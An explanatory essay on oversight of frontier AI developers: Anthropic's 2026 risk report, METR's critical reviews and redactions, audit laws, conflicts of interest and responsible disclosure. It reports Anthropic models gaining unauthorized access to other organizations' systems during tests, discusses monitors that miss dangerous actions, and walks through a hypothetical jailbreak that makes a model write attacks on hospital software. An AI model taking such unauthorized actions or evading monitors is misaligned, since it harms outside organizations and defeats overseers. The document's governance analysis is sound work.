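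*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's 186-page report for February to July, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse. It had not noticed the gap earlier, and outsiders could hardly have found it on their own.

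The report's section on misalignment works much like a safety case. It makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that serious misalignment the company has missed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent some of the harm anyway. This structure lets a critic say exactly which claim she rejects. But the evidence for these claims includes training records and monitoring logs, which Anthropic holds.

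### METR's October review

In October, METR reviewed the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

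They were much more critical of the argument. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

It matters that the company and the reviewer agreed for different reasons. In a simplified example, a catastrophe requires a model to have dangerous aims, be capable enough to act on them, and get past the safeguards. A company and a reviewer could judge the likelihood of each condition very differently and still reach the same total risk.

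| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has dangerous aims | 2% | 25% |
| Chance that it is capable enough | 50% | 1% |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | 10% | 40% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk from a later model that is certainly capable enough | 0.2% | 10% |

The figures are invented, and Anthropic's argument also relied partly on the models' limited abilities. But an official who recorded only that an independent reviewer agreed with the company would have no warning that the two would differ widely on the next model. She can use a true conclusion to decide about one model, and she can also learn from a good argument what would have to change for that conclusion to become false.

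This was not the first time METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, partly based on a survey of how people used its models. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone, but it agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model couldn't do the research.

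METR had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the August report, and they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since details of what the monitoring missed could help people evade it. But public readers formed a better opinion of the monitoring than the reviewers who had seen the examples, just as they would if a company reported only the tests it passed.

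The terms of the review were not very demanding. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and METR changed only minor wording and some of its methodology after Anthropic's comments. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting such a critical review appear. But when a company can veto reviews, the public can't be sure that it hasn't blocked a harsher one.

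### More access, but less published evidence

By the time that review came out, Anthropic had promised METR more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and report their conclusions.

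In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had much fuller access for this study, including scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, but it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but not what had been redacted.

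*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what the public was missing. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

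Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on X to the November study, saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but said the missing details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up their research. If faster AI research is dangerous, the risk of helping rivals is a safety reason for secrecy. But a company protecting its lead would say the same thing, and outsiders can't tell how much weight safety and commercial interest each had.

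Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades by reading companies' trade secrets in confidence. They can legally demand the secrets and don't need to publish them. METR has no such powers, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR also did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for the job. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit Anthropic, and that the company can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Beim's findings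 at the New York Fed make that comparison less reassuring.

METR's published criticism is some evidence that its ties have not made it deferential. Gyges is more convincing about authority, since an evaluator that needs a company's permission can embarrass the company but can't make it do anything.

Preparing for an outside review can lead a company to find problems it had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company discovered in August, while gathering transcripts for METR's review, that its search had missed a set containing a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

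### Reporting duties, audits and assessors

American states have begun to require some of this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

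A duty to report incidents covers only the ones a company notices, and Anthropic's first search missed one. How well the duty works also depends on the penalty for not reporting. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about 18 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Damage to the company's reputation might deter it more than the fine.

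Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to a company's records could check much of what outsiders now take on trust, such as whether the company ran the tests it listed and whether its monitoring was on.

Auditors will find it harder to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed standards that took decades to write, but there is no agreed standard for how much testing justifies calling a risk "low". If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily. The METR reviews were useful because METR also judged the argument.

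Auditors' independence also depends on who chooses and pays them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department designate some federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess frontier models under the June 2026 executive order. Developers wouldn't pay these assessors. The centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

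The proposal would remove one conflict of interest but could introduce another. The Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026. A center that relies on the department for money might find it hard to clear an Anthropic model that the department wanted to block. The order is also mainly about hacking, so the centers would do little to check claims about misalignment unless the government widened their task.

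### Whether weak evidence makes a track record more important

When the evidence about a product is weak, an official's opinion of the company counts for more. Suppose she thinks that 80% of one company's products are safe and 50% of another's. Each submits a product that has passed a test which 90% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones pass. She should then put the chances that the products are safe at 95% and 82%, a gap of 13 points. If 80% of unsafe products passed instead of 20%, the chances would be 82% and 53%, a gap of 29 points.

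A track record is also weak evidence when the tests behind it were weak. Madoff's record looked clean because nobody had checked his trades. Banks' estimates of their own risks were most misleading when the banks had the strongest reason to understate them. An AI developer whose models have never caused a catastrophe may have good safeguards, or its models may not yet have been able to cause one. If METR is right that limited capability is the main reason the risk was low in July, the lack of a catastrophe so far is little evidence that the safeguards will hold for more capable models.

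One of Anthropic's reasons for thinking that its models had no serious hidden misalignment was its experience with earlier models. That experience is relevant because the company trains its models in similar ways, but it becomes less relevant as models grow more capable, particularly if newer ones are better at recognizing tests.

A company's record of honesty should stay informative longer than its record of harmless products, because the same company will write the next report. Anthropic has volunteered much that made it look bad, including the gap in its filters. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's post on the August report, has sections on training on misaligned behavior and on an instance of unrestricted, unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. thezvi gives the company credit for such disclosures, as long as it isn't silently leaving out the worst. An outsider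 can't confirm that, though a reviewer who reads the unredacted version can come closer. Officials also need to remember that a company that reports its failures will have a worse-looking record than one that hides them.

A developer could build a better track record by making predictions that officials can check later. Before testing its next model, it could give a regulator a written forecast of how often the model will break the rules of a test, or which tasks it will fail. After several models, officials would know whether the company's confidence had been justified so far or whether it tends to underestimate its products. They would not learn about dangers that nobody had thought to forecast.

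## How AI companies and safety researchers can deal with governments

Written forecasts are one of several habits that would let officials check an AI developer's claims over time. The history of regulating drugs, banks and crops suggests others. Studies directly support only some of these habits, and those studies are about medicines, so the idea that any of the habits would work for AI is an inference.

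Safety researchers need separate advice because they want officials to believe a finding or adopt a policy, rather than approve a product. They may also have a funder, an employer or a cause that officials should know about.

### Habits that help companies earn trust

Acting on a regulator's advice is the habit with the best evidence behind it. Drug companies that changed a trial after the EMA criticized its design won approval about twice as often as those that did not, although the companies that changed were probably better run too. Following advice can delay an AI developer, and the advice may be wrong, since officials have far less experience with AI tests than with drug trials. A company that disagrees can reply in writing before it runs the tests, giving its reasons and an alternative. If the model then does badly, officials can see that the company didn't invent the objection to explain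 the failure.

Eric Chen, who worked at the FDA's medical device center for 16 years before joining Abbott Laboratories, told a conference that companies should ask how to improve their submissions instead of complaining (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts recommend targeted internal communication for sharing regulatory intelligence*). He said complaints had not made him want to work well with industry. He also recommended getting as much time as possible with the directors of FDA centers and offering to educate the agency.

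This is one former official's experience, and some of it is awkward. Complaints are sometimes justified, and a reviewer shouldn't judge a product by how polite its maker is. Meetings with directors can also leave out the staff who know the evidence best, as the Aduhelm working group left out the FDA's statisticians. A company can reduce this risk by asking for the reviewers to attend and by publishing whatever it teaches officials so that critics can correct it.

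Companies should also say in advance what result would count as failure. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared 55 large trials of heart treatments and supplements funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand, two did. Part of the drop may have come from better existing treatments, which are harder to improve on. But the drop is so large that researchers had probably been choosing favorable outcomes after seeing the data.

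An AI developer might promise to delay a release if the model completes more than five of 100 hacking exercises. If the model completes seven, the company can still argue that two exercises were faulty, but everyone will know it raised the objection after seeing the result. One drawback is that a rival with no stated limit can't publicly exceed one. Another is that published test details help developers train models to pass. The company could file the details confidentially with a regulator and publish them after the test. It could also change the details, as long as it dates and explains the change before seeing any results.

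Reporting bad results early is a good sign of integrity, but less research supports it, and the legal exposure can be large. Suppose that reporting a flaw promptly would cost a developer $5 million in delays, repairs and claims, while keeping quiet would cost $20 million if someone else found the flaw. Keeping quiet is then cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 25%. A company that nobody can inspect may therefore lose money by being honest, so honest companies have a reason to want outside checks on everyone.

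Governments can make it less risky for companies to report problems. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential program run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI regulator could make the same offer for flaws that a company reports before anyone is hurt, while leaving injured people free to sue.

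Giving officials the means to check a claim matters more than giving them a lot to read. Suppose a company has 100,000 monitoring logs, and 1% of them contain a dangerous action that its monitor missed. If officials pick 300 logs at random, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of those logs, but they may see none if the company picks the 300.

Officials or outside reviewers can read the logs on the company's premises, which protects trade secrets and details that would help attackers. The company will still want to redact some of their conclusions, and an arbitrator both sides chose beforehand could settle disputes over what to remove. There was no arbitrator when Anthropic redacted much of METR's November study, so readers had only the two parties' accounts of why.

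Finally, companies need written records that outlast the officials they deal with. Good minutes record whether an official had the authority to agree to something. A signed note might have settled, before the launch, whether Anthropic had approval to release Fable 5. But people speak less freely when someone is taking notes, and opponents in a lawsuit can demand the minutes. Short minutes of decisions and reasons, corrected by both sides within a week, should protect the company without recording every remark. American law also lets agencies withhold trade secrets from people who request government records.

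### What helps research reach officials

*A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covered 145 studies, mostly about health, from at least 59 countries. It counted how many studies named each factor as helping or hindering officials' use of evidence.

| Factor | Studies naming it as a help | Studies naming it as a barrier |
|---|---|---|
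| Whether officials can get hold of the research | 65 | 63 |
| Collaboration | 49 | 8 |
| Clear, relevant and reliable findings | 46 | 54 |
| Relationship with policymakers | 39 | 8 |
| Timing and opportunity | 24 | 42 |
| Policymakers' research skills | 22 | 26 |

About two thirds of the studies reported that contact and collaboration, a category that includes timing, helped. Some also described informal, unplanned contact as important. An earlier review of 24 studies found much the same, with personal contact as the main factor that helped.

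This is weaker support for building relationships than it looks, because it is mostly a count of opinions. Of the 145 studies, 109 used people's perceptions as evidence, while only 14 offered documentary proof of how officials had used evidence and 11 reported observations. Researchers often outnumbered officials in studies that included both, and a researcher whose paper an official ignored may find it easier to blame a lack of contact than the paper. Oliver and colleagues gave every study equal weight, did not assess their quality, and acknowledge that it is hard to say how much difference each factor makes.

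The studies also measured whether officials used research, not whether they were right to use it, so an official who relied on a friendly researcher's mistaken result would count as a success.

The finding about timing is easier to act on, and it doesn't require personal relationships. A researcher can find out when a committee will vote and send a clear two-page summary the week before, instead of a 60-page paper the month after. Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2016) concluded in a newer review, *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, that summaries are probably easier to understand than full reviews, but that it is unclear whether they make policymakers use the evidence more.

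### Issue advocates and honest brokers

*The Honest Broker* (2007), by the political scientist Roger Pielke, distinguishes two ways a scientist can advise on policy. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice by using research to argue for one option. An honest broker sets out the options and what each would probably do, and leaves the choice to the policymaker. In Pielke's analogy, when a visitor asks where to eat, an advocate recommends a restaurant and a broker describes what is available nearby.

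An advocate at a hearing on AI might argue that developers should need a license before releasing a powerful model. A broker would describe four options (licensing, compulsory audits, liability for harm and no new law) and explain which suits someone who mainly fears a catastrophe and which suits someone who mainly fears slowing down useful products.

Pielke accepts that scientists can give neutral advice or advocate for a policy, but he objects when they present advocacy as neutral advice. A researcher would be doing this if she told officials that "the science" requires a license for a model when the science shows only that the model can help with hacking. Whether that justifies a license also depends on how much people value the model's benefits. In some of the studies that Oliver and colleagues reviewed, officials valued clearly non-partisan researchers more, so a researcher has a practical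 reason to say whether she is advising or advocating.

A researcher who thinks AI could kill millions of people may feel that offering a neutral list of options would be avoiding her duty. She can advocate openly instead. The harder problem is that choosing which options to list, and in what order, requires judgment. Pielke thought a panel with varied views could often make these choices better than one person.

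AI companies and safety researchers both have to explain uncertainty to governments, and researchers may fear that admitting it will make officials trust them less. In experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020), people trusted a figure only slightly less when it came with a numerical range, while verbal hedges reduced trust more. The participants were members of the public, so officials might react differently.

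An official can do much more with a statement like "the model succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts, and we don't know whether ordinary users would find this method" than with "the model raises serious concerns". Researchers also need to make clear that "we found no dangerous ability in 40 hours of testing" doesn't mean "the model has no dangerous ability", because an official under pressure may hear it that way.

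### Funding and the Washington fellows

A researcher should disclose who pays her, any recent employer in the industry, any shares she owns, and any policy she is campaigning for. Some officials will discount good work because of these disclosures, and opponents will quote them, but opponents could use the same facts much more effectively if they uncovered them on their own. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) describes a new group, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, that had met two dozen lawmakers and got its first money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Those lawmakers had no way to judge whether the donors stood to gain.

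The best-known dispute over funding began in October 2023, when Politico reported on Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the summary in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows. The fellow in Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI, to which Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million in 2017. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries.

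Critics called this a conflict of interest. They feared the fellows would focus Congress on the long-term dangers of AI instead of rules that would restrict companies immediately.

Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the fellowship through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, defended its independence in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off", that Horizon took no policy positions, and that fellows and their host offices set their own agenda. Horizon refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes, and it had begun to raise funds elsewhere. On fellows from AI companies, he said some former employees were quite critical of those companies. Zwetsloot had briefly been a contractor for OpenAI himself.

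These replies deal well with the fear that a donor gives orders, but less well with selection. If most applicants come from circles that worry about AI causing human extinction, Congress will hear that worry more often even if nobody instructs a fellow to raise it. Offices chose their own fellows, though, and senators could ignore them. The evidence on officials who hope for industry jobs is also inconclusive, because it is mixed and mostly concerns people leaving government rather than entering it.

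Neither side showed that a fellow had changed a bill. Someone could look for an effect by comparing the hearings and bills of offices that got a fellow with those of offices that wanted one but weren't matched.

The fellowship continued after the dispute, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) was still advertising it to students in July 2026. Two months later, Mizell's *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (2026) revived the accusation against Moskovitz's grant-maker, by then renamed Coefficient Giving. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) made a similar accusation against groups with backers close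 to Anthropic.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replied with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10% or higher. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the accusations, but conceded that well-funded safety groups deserve scrutiny too.

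The survey is good evidence that grants did not create the worry. It can't show that any particular group's proposal is wise, so an official still has to judge each proposal on its merits.

### Whether to leave a frontier company

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to follow in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with preparing the next model for release. He does not expect government regulation to arrive in time. He also admits that he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

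Bengio is not neutral, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI and wants to hire such people. But he concedes that staff who stay have far more information and resources than the public.

The main argument for staying at an AI company is that without its most careful employees it would build the same models, but less safely. Employees can also warn the public without leaving. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two of Anthropic's research leaders publicly backed parts of Coxon's warning while keeping their jobs. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

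The disagreement depends largely on how easily a company can replace someone. If it can replace a researcher with someone nearly as good, it loses little when she leaves, and she can do a lot for an outside group that is short of skilled people. But if she is the only person who would object to a bad release, the company loses a check on its conduct.

An employee of an AI company knows about its current models, but government officials can't tell what her employer has discouraged her from saying. A former employee can usually speak more freely, within any confidentiality agreement, but her knowledge goes out of date with each new model. Some people look for a middle course. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) explains a move to METR, whose evaluators sometimes get access inside the companies, but only with the companies' consent.

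No study has tested whether people do more good by leaving an AI company or by staying. Anyone who stays could at least write down now what would make them leave, such as the company releasing a model that had failed the company's own test, and give the note to a friend. This would protect them against the self-deception Bengio describes, for the same reason that a company should set its pass mark before a test.

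### What governments can do

Governments can remove some of these conflicts cheaply. Open Philanthropy records a grant of $2,869,940 for the fellowship's entire 2022 group. Congress could pay that amount and choose the fellows itself. Zwetsloot agrees that fellowships are not a long-term solution and that government needs permanent in-house expertise. Hiring those experts is difficult because AI companies offer far more than the $105,000 that most Horizon fellows earned.

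Rotating staff makes it harder for a company to cultivate one official, but an agency with three experts on a subject would lose too much expertise by moving one every year. State and federal examiners in the United States take turns examining banks. A similar arrangement may work better for AI, with two agencies taking turns leading the review of the same developer and reading each other's files. That costs more, and companies will complain about answering the same questions twice.

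Governments can also publish records of their meetings with companies, as the European Commission has done since 2014 for commissioners and their closest advisers. A reader learns little from an entry like "discussion of AI policy", so a useful record would include what the company asked for and the documents it handed over. Companies may switch to phone calls to avoid the record, unless the disclosure rule covers every contact about a pending decision.

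Small organizations need more than permission to take part in regulatory decisions. Von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, cites the Canada Energy Regulator, which pays non-industry groups and individuals to prepare evidence and attend hearings. Two Peruvian regulators publish a table of the comments they received, with reasons for accepting or rejecting each, so a small group can at least see whether anyone answered its argument. Without such support, industry views can prevail. An expert group that advised the EU on AI ethics had 52 members, only four of them ethicists, and it removed some proposed red lines, including on autonomous weapons, to give what industry members called a more positive vision. Paying for participation also lets officials choose whom to fund, so they should publish the criteria before anyone applies.

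### From a private report to public evidence

Suppose a university researcher funded by a safety charity finds that a certain style of request makes a released model write working attacks on hospital software. One reasonable response, described below, is based on how people report ordinary software flaws.

She stops before touching any real hospital's system. Then she writes 50 new requests in the same style, decides what will count as success, and runs each request once. The model complies with 34 of them, or 68%, with a plausible range of about 54% to 79%. An older public model complies with three of the same requests. This comparison matters because officials and Anthropic later disagreed about whether the Fable 5 jailbreak gave users anything they couldn't already get elsewhere.

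The same day, the researcher sends the company the requests, the logs, the counts, the name of her funder and a proposed publication date. Software researchers often allow 90 days, as Google's Project Zero team does. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University usually allows 45. It can also act as a go-between if she fears the company will sue her or close her account for breaking its terms of use.

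A safety researcher who finds a way to misuse a company's AI model should tell the government's testers at once if she sees signs that attackers already know the method. Otherwise, she should give the company a week or so first. Her message to the testers should include everything they need to repeat her test and say what she doesn't know, such as whether the method works for other kinds of attack. She should ask them to run the test themselves before anyone restricts the model, so that officials don't have to rely on the word of someone they don't know.

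On day 20 the company says it has fixed the flaw. She repeats the 50 requests and the model complies once. She then writes 50 with different wording, and it complies 15 times. The company has blocked her phrasing and left much of the weakness in place. She sends the new results to the company and the testers, and offers to extend the deadline if the company gives a date for a better fix.

If a company stops answering a safety researcher who has reported a flaw in its model, she can go to an authority with legal powers. In Europe, she can go to the European Commission, which can examine the model itself. California accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers, though a flaw that has hurt nobody may not qualify.

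On day 90 she publishes the counts, the model version, the dates, the company's reply and her funding. She leaves out the working requests because other companies' models may have the same weakness. She gives those requests to government testers and a few researchers with no connection to her or her funder. Publication also serves the aim of an October 2026 open letter, signed by Yoshua Bengio among others, that calls for AI breaches to be made public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). If one of the outside researchers gets a very different rate, she adds it to the page next to her own.
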